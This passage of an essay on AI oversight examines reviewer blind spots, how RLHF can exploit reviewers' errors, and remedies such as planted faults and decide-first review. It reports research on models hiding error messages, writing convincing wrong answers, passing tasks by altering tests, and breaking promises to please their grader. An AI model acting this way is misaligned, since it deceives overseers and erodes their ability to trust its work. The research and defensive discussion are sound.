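*Visual Persuasion* (Cherep et al., 2026) optimized pictures to appeal to AI models, then tested the pictures on people. The study used 100 pictures each of products, houses, hotels and job applicants. An image editor made each picture more appealing in a single step. Software then repeatedly proposed further edits, had an AI model compare the results, and used the model's criticism to write the next instruction.

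These edits had no perturbation budget and were easy to see. An edit might move a product from a plain background to a furnished room, or give an applicant a suit and a smile. The editor had instructions to keep the product, building or person the same.

The three experiments involved 154 people in total. In the first, 64 participants chose between pictures of different items, such as two houses. The table shows how often they chose each version of a picture when it appeared, for the optimization method that AI models preferred most often.

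| Pictures | Original | Single edit | Optimized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 34% | 50% | 68% |
| Houses | 25% | 65% | 65% |
| Job applicants | 19% | 69% | 72% |
| Products | 38% | 52% | 60% |
| All | 29% | 59% | 66% |

The difference between original and optimized pictures was 37 percentage points for people and 35 to 51 points for the nine AI models tested, so the effect of better presentation carried over to people almost in full. By contrast, people's choices barely differed from chance in the paired-picture experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues, which used small perturbations.

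Much less of the benefit of optimization itself carried over to people. Most of the effect on people came from the single edit, and optimization added a statistically significant gain for only one of the three methods. When the three methods' final pictures were compared with each other, the AI models had strong preferences. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for example, chose one method's pictures 76% of the time and another's 14%. In the same test, 50 people chose the three methods' pictures 52%, 51% and 48% of the time, with no significant differences. People and models evidently both favor warm light and tidy settings, but they don't share the finer preferences that the search found.

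Choosing the better-looking picture is not always a mistake. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that some edits may add real value, and an evening photograph may be a fair way to show a hotel that looks better in the evening. But some of the edits to houses added patios and pools. A buyer who picks a house for a pool that exists only in the picture has perceived the picture correctly but drawn a false conclusion about the house.

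In the third experiment, with 40 people, software evened out features such as lighting and background between the two pictures before participants chose. This weakened their preference for the optimized picture.

### Why reviewers face failures of judgement as well as perception

People in the two-square task recognized every smiling and sad face but misjudged a side they had mostly stopped checking. A list of the rewards they had missed would have helped them, but a larger screen or a longer look would not. Likewise, readers of a persuasive explanation can see every word and still trust the wrong answer. These are failures of judgement, in which a person sees the evidence accurately but draws the wrong conclusion from it or relies on the wrong source. The space-bar task falls between a failure of perception and a failure of judgement, because people probably recognized most of the rare symbols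 but pressed out of habit.

A reviewer who approves an AI agent's actions can misread the evidence or trust the agent too much. Suppose an agent asks for permission to delete a folder and provides a screenshot that appears to show a backup. An adversarial perturbation could make the reviewer misread the screenshot. The reviewer also has to decide how far to rely on the agent's explanation and past record, and two hundred sensible requests in a row could lead them to skip the check that would have revealed the missing backup. Protecting the screenshot against tampering would not prevent this misplaced trust.

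However, the evidence comes from artificial tasks. Participants in the experiments by Dezfouli and colleagues earned 40 cents and sometimes a small bonus, and the adversary controlled almost everything they could learn about the task. Professional reviewers have more at stake and can consult colleagues, written rules and outside records.

The adversaries in the two-square and trivia games also depended on frequent, clear feedback. Musaffar and colleagues caution that their method suits tasks in which everyone soon learns who was right, which is uncommon in practice. Without that feedback, an adversary would find it harder to predict a reviewer's trust, but the reviewer would also find it harder to notice bad advice.

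Another limitation is that most of the models described people in general. Dezfouli and colleagues' recurrent network took account of each person's past choices but used the same parameters for everyone. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' results suggest that individuals can differ a great deal. The study's effect size of 1.16, if measured from an even split, implies a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points between participants. If the results followed a bell curve, roughly one person in eight would have chosen the target less than half the time. A model fitted to one reviewer's history might steer that person more effectively, but there is little evidence either way. Musaffar and colleagues fitted the psychological version of their trust model to the players' own first ten rounds, and it did less damage than the neural network trained on earlier games. But ten rounds is little data,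 and the two versions also differed in design, so the comparison does not show whether personal fitting helps.

An adversary can also push people into situations that are missing from its model's data, where the model predicts poorly. This may be one reason the adversary in the two-square task did better against simulated people than against real ones. To correct this, Dezfouli and colleagues propose adding the new responses to the data, refitting the model and repeating the process. A company that keeps training an AI system on its reviewers' approvals would routinely collect such responses, even if it did not intend to steer anyone.

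## How training on human approval can find reviewers' blind spots

A company that trains an AI system on its reviewers' approvals can end up steering those reviewers without meaning to. Training makes the kinds of output that reviewers approve more common. Reviewers approve some outputs because they are good and others because they misjudge them, and the training process receives the same signal in both cases:

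approval = quality + error

Suppose a reviewer correctly rates one output 7, but gives another an 8 when its quality is only 4. The worse output gets the higher rating. Any process that selects for approval therefore favours outputs that the reviewer greatly overrates, as well as good ones.

Training can exploit a reviewer's error only if the error recurs. If a tired reviewer approves a bad output by accident, similar outputs will score badly next time, and over many ratings such accidents cancel out. A reviewer with a blind spot overrates the same kind of output every time, so training can exploit the error.

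### How rare errors come to dominate

Small errors do limited harm. Suppose quality and error vary independently along bell curves with variances σ²(quality) and σ²(error). Among outputs whose approval is a points above average, the average error is:

a · σ²(error) / (σ²(quality) + σ²(error))

If the error's standard deviation is a third of quality's, a tenth of the apparent improvement is error and the rest is real, so stricter selection still produces better outputs.

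Rare but very large errors behave differently. Suppose 1 output in 1,000 hits a blind spot and outscores every honest output, meaning every output that the reviewer judges correctly. If software generates N outputs and keeps the one with the highest approval, the chance that the winner hits the blind spot is:

1 − 0.999^N

The table also shows the average quality of the winner, assuming that the quality of honest outputs follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that outputs in the blind spot are of average quality.

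| Outputs compared | Chance that the winner hits the blind spot | Average quality of the winner | Average quality if there were no blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.0 | 3.9 |

Approval rises with every row, but quality rises and then falls back to that of an output picked at random.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a general result of this kind. With V for quality, X for error and t for the approval an output must reach, it shows that under certain conditions:

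E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

Under the theorem, outputs that pass an extremely high bar for approval are on average no better than unselected ones. This mainly requires that extreme reviewer errors be much more common than extreme quality, so that a very high approval score nearly always comes from a very large error. The theorem also assumes that error and quality are independent. If reviewers' largest errors occurred mainly on bad outputs, the selected outputs would be worse than average.

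Most companies use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rather than simply picking the best of N outputs. People compare pairs of outputs, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which they will prefer. The AI system then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model has the same role as the surrogate network in an attack on images. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes a similar rise and fall in RLHF. True performance improves for a while and then often declines, even though the reward model's scores almost always keep improving.

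Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the system's original behaviour. With β for the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(approval / β)

Suppose all honest outputs get equal approval, and blind-spot outputs, originally 1 in 1,000, score 7β higher. After training, the blind-spot outputs make up 52% of what the system produces. If they score only 2β higher, they stay below 1%. A stronger penalty (a larger β) therefore offers some protection, but it holds back real improvements in the same way.

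A low error rate on random samples is weak evidence that a reviewer will judge outputs correctly when they are selected for approval. The reviewer in the table is right about 99.9% of random outputs but wrong about 63% of those selected as the best of 1,000. An auditor who checks 300 random outputs has a 74% chance of seeing no blind-spot output. Checking about 3,000 gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one, but an auditor with the same blind spot would approve it.

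A system can learn to exploit reviewers' blind spots without intending to deceive anyone. The software that perturbs a photograph of a cat keeps whatever changes raise the score, without any beliefs about the viewer. Training on human approval likewise reinforces whatever outputs score well.

### Where the argument comes from

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that human judgment, however one collects it, will be surprisingly poor on many inputs because of trickery, threats, faults in the rating software or stranger causes. Optimizing aggressively for approval would tend to find those inputs, and a system trained to imitate the reviewer would have the same weaknesses.

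Christiano thought that the difficulty of finding a bad input matters more than how often one turns up at random. Software that generates thousands of outputs will find even a blind spot that covers only 1 output in 1,000, without a deliberate search. As a remedy, he proposed splitting each input into small parts and evaluating them separately.

Wei Dai, who also writes about AI safety, later compared human values to brittle classifiers and saw no reason to expect the values to be more reliable in unfamiliar situations. Even an AI system that sincerely tried to find out what people want might in effect search for adversarial examples to their values, such as a moral argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. He added that manipulation is easier to optimize than protection against it, because software can check whether a person has accepted a claim, but nobody has a simple test that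 separates manipulation from useful information.

One objection is that people can reason slowly and notice when something is wrong, and careful reasoning has worked well in conditions very different from those in which it evolved. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning often check each other, which protects people from many tricks by other people. He doubted that this protection would hold against much stronger optimization, partly because intuition and reasoning can err in the same direction. Both sides argued mostly by analogy, but OpenAI had already come across a small practical case.

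### A robot hand that only appeared to grasp

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early version of RLHF, developed with DeepMind. A simulated robot starts by moving at random. Occasionally, a person watches two short clips of it and picks the better one. The software fits a reward function to these choices, trains the robot on it, and selects new pairs of clips for the person to compare where its reward predictions are least certain. The researchers taught a simulated figure to do a backflip with about 900 such comparisons. The evaluator spent less than an hour on them while the system gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience, so a person saw only a small part of what the figure did during training.

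In another task, a robot was supposed to grasp an object. It learned instead to put its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp from that one angle. Raters watching through the same camera could all have mistaken this for a grasp. This would be a shared miss, an error that all reviewers make on the same case, so adding reviewers does not remove it.

OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth. OpenAI does not report how often the trick worked or how long it took anyone to notice. The case shows that training on approval can find a weakness in human vision without an attacker, but it provides little evidence about how often this happens.

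### Reviewers who see only part of what happened

The robot's evaluators had only one viewpoint. People who review AI agents are often missing much more information, since an agent may run hundreds of commands and report only a summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) mathematically analysed what RLHF learns from such reviewers.

The standard theory assumes that the reviewer sees everything. Write G(s) for the true value of a sequence of events s, σ for the S-shaped logistic function and β for how consistently the reviewer chooses (here β is not the penalty from the earlier formula). The reviewer prefers s to another sequence s′ with probability:

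P(s preferred to s′) = σ(β · [G(s) − G(s′)])

With enough comparisons, software can use these probabilities to work out the difference in value between any two sequences. Lang and colleagues replaced G(s) with the value the reviewer expects, given what the reviewer has seen and believes about the parts that were hidden. They proved that RLHF then favours the system whose behaviour looks best to the reviewer, even with unlimited comparisons. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the reviewer.

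Their main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 and an untouched computer is worth 0. A reviewer who sees an error message rates the attempt −5. A reviewer who sees no message might think there is a 90% chance that the assistant did nothing and a 10% chance that it failed and hid the error. The expected value is then:

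0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5

Hiding the message raises the rating by 4.5 points, even though the computer's state is the same. If the reviewer always assumed that a missing message meant failure, hiding it would not raise the rating.

Lang and colleagues call this pattern deceptive inflation. The system makes reviewers overestimate its results by more than they would if it behaved in the truly best way. The other pattern is overjustification, in which the system accepts a worse result to stop reviewers from underestimating it, for example by filling the screen with detailed logs when a quiet installation would have been better. If the system that looks best is not the best one, it must show at least one of these patterns. Deception in this sense is defined by what reviewers come to believe and requires no intent.

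The errors would disappear if reviewers knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly, which Lang and colleagues call unrealistic. They also found that developers who know the reviewer's beliefs and correct for them can sometimes recover the true values, but in other realistic cases no amount of feedback can settle which of several value functions is right.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) applies the theory to evaluators who lack the time or capacity to assess everything an agent did. It defines evaluation error as the average value an agent appears to achieve minus the average value it really achieves. This is the error term in "approval = quality + error", averaged over the agent's behaviour.

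### Models that became more convincing without becoming more accurate

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the argument on people. One language model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote short programs. People judged each model's outputs from before and after RLHF, on 250 questions per task.

Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a passage was right, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators did not know which version of the model had produced an output, and they earned more for correct judgments.

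The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one based on judgments of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot answers. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. In a pilot study, evaluators typically wrote only two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests available.

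| Training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved | All judgments that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. Laziness does not explain the result, because evaluators used the full three minutes for the questions, spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds versus 540), and wrote slightly more tests for them.

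After RLHF, the question-answering model's invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. The programming model's wrong programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on tests, and some of these programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. One of them passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. Before RLHF, the model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easy to find.

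When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the effect. They also tried a method that had detected planted bad behaviour in another model almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on theirs. Tools designed to catch intentional deception may therefore miss errors that arise through selection.

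However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with the experiment when they re-examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the software cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the passage. Training could therefore reward the model for sounding right but hardly for being right. According to the critique, the original researchers said they had limited the information by design, but their paper does not mention this.

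Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used the general reward model, this time with a newer language model and complete passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the test with human evaluators, the version with the specific reward model, or the programming experiment. In the programming experiment, the software had cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

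Given the critique, the original figures are a poor guide to ordinary RLHF, but a more accurate model's remaining mistakes could still be harder to catch. Suppose a model improves from 50% to 72% accuracy, while the share of its wrong answers that people approve rises from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment. Wrong answers that people approve would fall slightly, from 23% to 20% of all answers, because the model makes fewer errors, even though reviewers would miss most of those that remain.

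Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from users rather than paid annotators. The flaws they found also resemble the situation Lang and colleagues analysed, in which the judge cannot see the facts that determine whether an output is good. The original results are most relevant to such tasks.

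### Models that side with their grader

A system can exploit a reviewer's blind spot without representing the reviewer internally, but a system that does represent the reviewer could deliberately aim for approval. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether training encourages this, using versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training.

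A model that wants to please its grader behaves the same as one that wants to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader and developers agree. To tell these models apart, the researchers trained two copies of each saved version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the two parties disagreed. In one copy's documents, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task finished. The documents described only what each party wanted, without showing any AI system acting on it.

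In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain file-editing tool, and could then complete the task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

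The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. In 14 coding tests that measured harmless matters of style, models also tended to favor the grader over users, leadership or European law more as training progressed. Their preferences changed comparatively little when the documents set users against leadership instead. Later versions therefore became more sensitive to the grader in particular, not just to authority in general.

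A system that acts on beliefs about its judge makes the problem of blind spots worse, because it might exploit a weakness it has only read about. If it only repeated what scored well in training, it would first have to come across the weakness by chance. Højmark and colleagues did not test this, and they used an automated grader, so their results do not show that a model can find errors in human judgment. Most of their tests were short programming tasks, and the evidence that sensitivity to the grader grows during training comes from a single run of one model family.

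### Can fresh ratings correct the errors?

Some AI safety researchers accept that systems exploit their reward models but think this makes training less efficient, not less safe. Developers keep asking people to rate the system's latest outputs during training. If the system has learned to exploit the reward model, people see strange outputs and rate them badly. Developers then train the reward model on these ratings, which stops that exploit from working but means they need to collect more ratings overall.

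If this process never settled down, the system would move from one exploit to the next. People could see that its outputs were useless, so the system would probably not be dangerous. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to reduce the number of ratings they need. RLHF has produced useful products under these conditions, and larger reward models and more data reduce the problem. On this view, a few rounds of reward for odd outputs should not much affect how a system behaves elsewhere.

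The last of these claims now has some evidence against it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models on programming tasks, which the models learned to pass by changing the tests. Højmark and colleagues tested these models too. With this training, the average shift toward the grader's preferred coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Rewarding one kind of exploit seems to have made both models more responsive to graders in general.

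The rest of the reply is convincing for errors that people notice. To see where it fails, divide the error in two:

reward model's score = quality + human error + reward model's own error

New ratings reflect both quality and human error. With enough of them, the reward model's own error shrinks toward zero, but the human error remains because raters keep making it. Lang and colleagues' proof supports the same conclusion, since it holds even with unlimited comparisons.

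Removing the reward model's own errors can increase how often the selected output exploits a human blind spot. Suppose 1 output in 1,000 exploits the reward model alone, another 1 in 1,000 exploits the reviewer's blind spot, and both kinds get the same top score. The highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs then has a 43% chance of exploiting the reward model alone and a 43% chance of exploiting the blind spot. Once fresh ratings have eliminated the first kind, the chance that it exploits the blind spot rises to 63%. Total failures fall from 86% to 63%, so the extra ratings are worthwhile, but reviewers approve all the failures that remain.

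Simulated reviewers cannot show how serious this problem is. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies repeated rounds of fresh preference data, but replaces human labellers with a larger reward model. The experiment defines quality by that model's preferences, so the simulated labellers cannot be wrong.

New ratings can correct a human error if it comes to light later. If a program that looked right crashes a week after its approval, a new rating can take the crash into account. The robot hand error could be corrected because someone noticed it. But if an AI system writes a misleading summary of a document that nobody rereads, nothing reveals the error. Wen and colleagues point out that developers who check a few outputs themselves may also be misled.

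The cost of reliable ratings can also become a safety problem. If they are very expensive for some task, a company under commercial pressure may use fewer of them or rely on a cheaper measure that is easier to exploit.

### How much of this evidence concerns perception?

Only the robot hand misled what people saw, and even there the camera view lacked the information needed to judge depth. Wen and colleagues' evaluators could read every word and line of code, but they had little time and incomplete tests, and they faced plausible arguments. In Lang and colleagues' example, the reviewer reads the log correctly, but the log omits an error message. These are limits of knowledge, time and judgment, and a longer review or a fuller record could reduce many of them.

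None of these experiments tested whether approval training can produce images that work like the adversarial perturbations of Gaziv and colleagues, which led people to name the wrong animal. The selection argument applies to such images in principle, but training has to find them first. An image generator optimized against an ordinary reward model might mostly find patterns that affect the model but not people, as is largely the case with perturbations from ordinary networks.

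Repeatedly collecting fresh ratings might make the reward model a better guide to people's perceptual blind spots. In each round, people rate the images that exploited the reward model, and the model is trained to score them as people do. This resembles adversarial training, with human raters supplying the correct labels, and adversarially trained networks have proved much better surrogates for human vision than ordinary ones. The idea is speculative, since robust networks also label many pictures differently than people do.

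A simulated grasping task would be a good way to test whether training on human approval finds reviewers' blind spots. The simulator records whether the hand is touching the object, so researchers could train a robot through many rounds of fresh ratings and count how often raters approve a grasp that never happened. If the count fell to zero, ordinary retraining would have been enough to fix the problem. If it rose or levelled off above zero while the raters became more satisfied, the training would have found a way to fail that they could not see.

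## Improving what reviewers see and how they look

OpenAI stopped evaluators from approving false robot grasps by changing the display. A company can also give reviewers more time, let them practise on known faults, or ask them to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. These measures address different weaknesses, and most of the evidence for them comes from laboratory tasks or from similar jobs such as baggage screening.

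### More time to look

Without a time limit, people recognized most of the adversarial cats and dogs that Veerabadran and colleagues showed them, but the extra time may not have removed the perturbation's influence. The adversarial images still caused 4.6 percentage points more errors than the flipped controls, compared with 4 to 9 points more in brief exposures. The comparison is rough because the brief test used different participants and three pairs of categories instead of one, but the excess errors did not obviously shrink. A longer look may help least with borderline pictures. Elsayed and colleagues show a cat that already resembled a dog, and they note that the effect of a subtle perturbation on this image is visible even when people look for a long time.

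Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations from robust networks disrupted recognition about as much after 800 milliseconds as after 100. The importance of this result depends on how much people normally gain from the extra time. *Can Deep Learning Recognize Subtle Human Activities?* (2020) tested 54 people on unaltered photographs with questions such as whether someone was drinking. Their accuracy rose from 72–80% at 50 milliseconds to more than 90% at 800. But people recognize plain objects almost at once. In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014), people who saw a picture for 100 milliseconds reached about 92% of the accuracy they had with 2 seconds.

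Naming an animal is closer to the second task, so the lack of improvement up to 800 milliseconds is weak evidence about the effect of a longer look. In their later work with monkeys, Gaziv and colleagues changed the picture every 200 milliseconds to imitate natural eye movements, and at that pace 800 milliseconds allows only about four glances.

The targeted pictures appeared for 200 milliseconds and covered about 6 degrees of the visual field, or roughly 6 cm on a screen 60 cm away. No one has tested whether people would still name the wrong animal after looking for ten seconds or a minute, or after enlarging the picture and examining its parts.

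Longer looks also reduce how many items a reviewer can check. In eight hours, a reviewer can check 5,760 items at 5 seconds each, but only 480 at a minute each. A company would have to reserve long looks for selected cases, and it could easily select the wrong ones if a misleading picture looks ordinary at first glance.

### More views and less clutter

*Can laptops be left inside passenger bags if motion imaging is used* tested whether extra viewpoints help airport screeners, using an X-ray machine that offers several views of a bag and moving images. Motion imaging improved threat detection slightly, but not enough to make up for the clutter of a laptop left in the bag. Screeners did much better when the laptop went through separately, and best when they also had moving images.

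Removing clutter may be just as useful to someone reviewing an AI agent's work. If one of an agent's 300 commands deleted a customer database, showing the reviewer that command alone would probably help more than a second summary of all 300.

A display can also add information that the eye cannot obtain. Baggage scanners typically colour metal blue, organic material orange and extremely dense objects black, as *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* explains. The colours are less reliable where objects overlap, because the scanner usually averages the objects' properties, so an object's colour depends partly on what lies above or below it.

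In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents. An analyst in the middle of a cyberattack needs enough information to accept, override or reverse an action, whereas an auditor may later need the full record. Dykstra also proposes a register of residual unknowns, which lists what nobody has tested or explained. For example, it might include that a software fix blocks the known attacks but that nobody has tried related ones. Such a list could help reviewers notice omissions, which are easy to miss because nothing on the screen shows them. The proposal is conceptual, and Dykstra reports no experiments with reviewers.

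The clearest measured gain from changing the display comes from the study of hateful messages hidden in generated landscapes. Annotators at first missed a third of the complete messages, but found them in blurred and shrunken copies. This required a second look at every picture that had seemed clean.

### Why attackers can plan for a blur

Blurring, compressing or shifting a picture before a network processes it can also weaken an attack on the network. In a well-known example that Elsayed and colleagues reproduce, a perturbation changes a network's answer from "panda" to "gibbon". The perturbation is smaller than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, so saving the picture in that format erases it.

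The protection fails if the attacker includes the alteration in the search. Write T for a transformation drawn at random, such as a small rotation or a blur. The attacker then solves:

maximize over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε the average over T of log P(t | T(x + δ))

Suppose a defender averages each block of four pixels. A perturbation that raises two of them by 8 levels and lowers the other two by 8 disappears, because the changes cancel. A perturbation that raises all four by 8 survives, although it has the same L∞ size. An attacker who does not know about the averaging may choose the first perturbation, but one who includes the averaging in the search will find the second. Random transformations are harder to plan for, but an attacker can try many of them during the search and keep the changes that work on average. Elsayed and colleagues describe a perturbed cat image that a network still labels "computer"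 after such transformations, and a patch that makes networks answer "toaster" from several viewpoints.

The experiments on people already used this method. Elsayed and colleagues simulated the retina with a differentiable blur, so gradient descent could account for it, and Veerabadran and colleagues included random rotations, shifts and changes of size in their search. The perturbations still biased people's choices. Leaning back or moving the picture is therefore unlikely to be a dependable defence, although neither team compared blurred and unblurred displays to measure how much bias would remain.

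Blurring would probably help even less against perturbations from robust networks, which alter outlines and other coarse features. It might even hurt by removing the fine detail that would have revealed the original animal. This is an inference from what the perturbations look like, and a simple experiment could settle it by comparing people's responses to the same altered pictures with and without a blur.

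Elsayed and colleagues observe that perturbations made to survive changes of viewpoint sometimes look more meaningful to people, with features that resemble the computer or the toaster. These features might persuade someone who glances at the picture, but they also give a careful inspector something to notice.

Reviewers should therefore see altered copies beside the original, not in place of it. Replacing the original creates a new risk, as when the noise-removal software made intelligible recordings unintelligible. If reviewers would give different answers for the original and a copy, the case deserves a closer look.

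### Text in a standard form

A reviewer who approves a payment judges the characters on the screen, but the computer acts on the codes stored for those characters. Letters from different alphabets can look identical, and some characters take up no space. A name that looks familiar may therefore refer to a different account than the reviewer expects.

Software can expose these differences before anyone reads the text. It can convert equivalent characters to one standard form, replace invisible ones with visible marks, and highlight a letter from an alphabet that the rest of the word does not use. Knowing about this check helps an attacker less than knowing about a blur, because the set of characters is finite and software can examine every one. The computer must then act on the standardized text that the reviewer approved, or what it processes may still differ from what the reviewer saw.

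The marks will sometimes flag harmless text, such as a sentence that mixes Greek and English, and readers may learn to ignore them. Standardizing the characters also doesn't address false statements written in ordinary letters. The case for it is based on how computers store text, not on experiments with reviewers.

### Planted faults and practice

People tend to miss rare targets, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. Many airports counter it with threat image projection, in which the scanner inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener then learns whether they caught it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that screeners therefore see threats more often and get feedback they would otherwise rarely receive. The method also lets the airport measure each screener's performance. The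 paper argues that the feedback could improve detection by raising motivation, but it doesn't show that this happens.

The laboratory figures give a rough idea of the possible gain. Suppose 200 of 10,000 AI outputs (2%) are faulty, and reviewers miss faults at the rates Fleck and Mitroff measured without corrections: 31% when the fault frequency is 2%, 19% when it is 10%, and 10% when it is 50%.

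| Planted faults | Share of outputs with a fault | Real faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 62 |
| 889 | 10% | 38 |
| 9,600 | 50% | 20 |

The first 889 planted faults would help reviewers catch 24 real ones that they would otherwise miss, for about 9% more work. Catching another 18 would nearly double the original workload. The calculation assumes that reviewers respond to planted faults exactly as they do to real ones. Crude insertions that people learn to recognize would not produce these gains.

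Evidence from medicine is less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images. Planting may still be useful, since the comparison was with another safeguard, but a company that already pays for a second reader has less reason to expect a further gain from it.

An alternative that takes fewer resources is to give reviewers a burst of practice in which faults are common before their normal work. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* notes that such bursts can change the low-prevalence effect in the laboratory and calls for research on practical changes in clinics.

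The wrong kind of feedback can undo the benefit. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of people checking identity documents for fakes, concludes that its data do not support feedback as a remedy. When genuine and fake documents were not equally common, explicit feedback changed how readily people called a document fake. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* reports a mammography experiment where exaggerated feedback about misses made people too willing to report cancer.

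The two results are consistent if people use feedback to learn how common faults are. Accurate feedback on routine work mostly confirms that nothing was wrong, so reviewers learn to expect no faults, while feedback that emphasizes misses teaches them to expect faults. Organizations usually can't give immediate feedback on real cases, because if they already knew the right answer, they wouldn't need a reviewer. They can give it on planted faults because they know where they put them.

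A reviewer can become more willing to report faults without becoming better at seeing them. The measures d′ (sensitivity) and c (reluctance to report), introduced earlier for inattentional blindness, separate these two changes. For example, a reviewer might have a d′ of 2.0 for ordinary faults, and practice might lower their c from 0.5 to 0. The last row of the table adds faults that an optimization process has disguised so well that the reviewer's d′ for them is only 0.2. The reviewer judges these faults by the same standard of evidence.

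| Result | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary faults missed | 31% | 16% |
| Sound outputs wrongly flagged | 7% | 16% |
| Disguised faults missed | 90% | 79% |

With 200 ordinary faults among 10,000 outputs, the reviewer would catch about 30 more of the faults and wrongly flag about 900 more sound outputs. Most of the disguised faults would still get through. Planted cases are also limited, because they can contain only faults their designers know about. If the designers share the reviewer's blind spot, the test will not cover it.

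How well other remedies work also depends on the task. In one experiment, people missed far fewer targets when they could correct hasty answers, but *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* reports that this had only a marginal effect when the search was difficult. The paper lists colour cues, false feedback and rewards among the other attempted remedies and says the best approach is still unknown.

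Searchers look at fewer objects in each picture when targets are rare, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. A checklist, or software that presents one region at a time, could make reviewers look everywhere. Neither would help reviewers who look straight at a fault and fail to recognize it, and a reviewer using a checklist may start ticking boxes out of habit.

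Shorter shifts are meant to reduce fatigue and wandering attention. The study that linked missed targets to mind wandering did not vary session length, so it offers no basis for choosing between a one-hour and a four-hour shift. An organization could investigate this by planting known faults throughout the day and tracking when reviewers miss more of them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends this general approach of measuring the quality of oversight from what reviewers do, which it calls behavioural monitoring.

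### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Automation bias needs a different remedy, because the reviewer can see the evidence but gives too much weight to the machine's answer. Adding an explanation often doesn't help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

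Cognitive forcing functions interrupt a reviewer's quick acceptance of an AI's answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and a requirement to name an alternative explanation. In a decide-first procedure, the reviewer studies the case and records an answer before seeing the AI's. According to *AI Watchdog*, forcing functions have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have in single-decision tasks.

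In the earlier experiment with cell samples, wrong advice added roughly 30 percentage points of error, which a perfect decide-first procedure could remove. But people who always kept their first answers would also lose the benefit of correct advice, which had cut errors by about 9 points. On these figures, ignoring the advice is better unless the AI is right more than about three-quarters of the time.

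Forcing functions do not always work, since people can enter a required answer without thinking about it. *AI Watchdog* also describes a study of 373 people making psychiatric judgments about the risk of violence, in which three such interventions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. They worked especially poorly for participants who didn't much enjoy effortful thinking.

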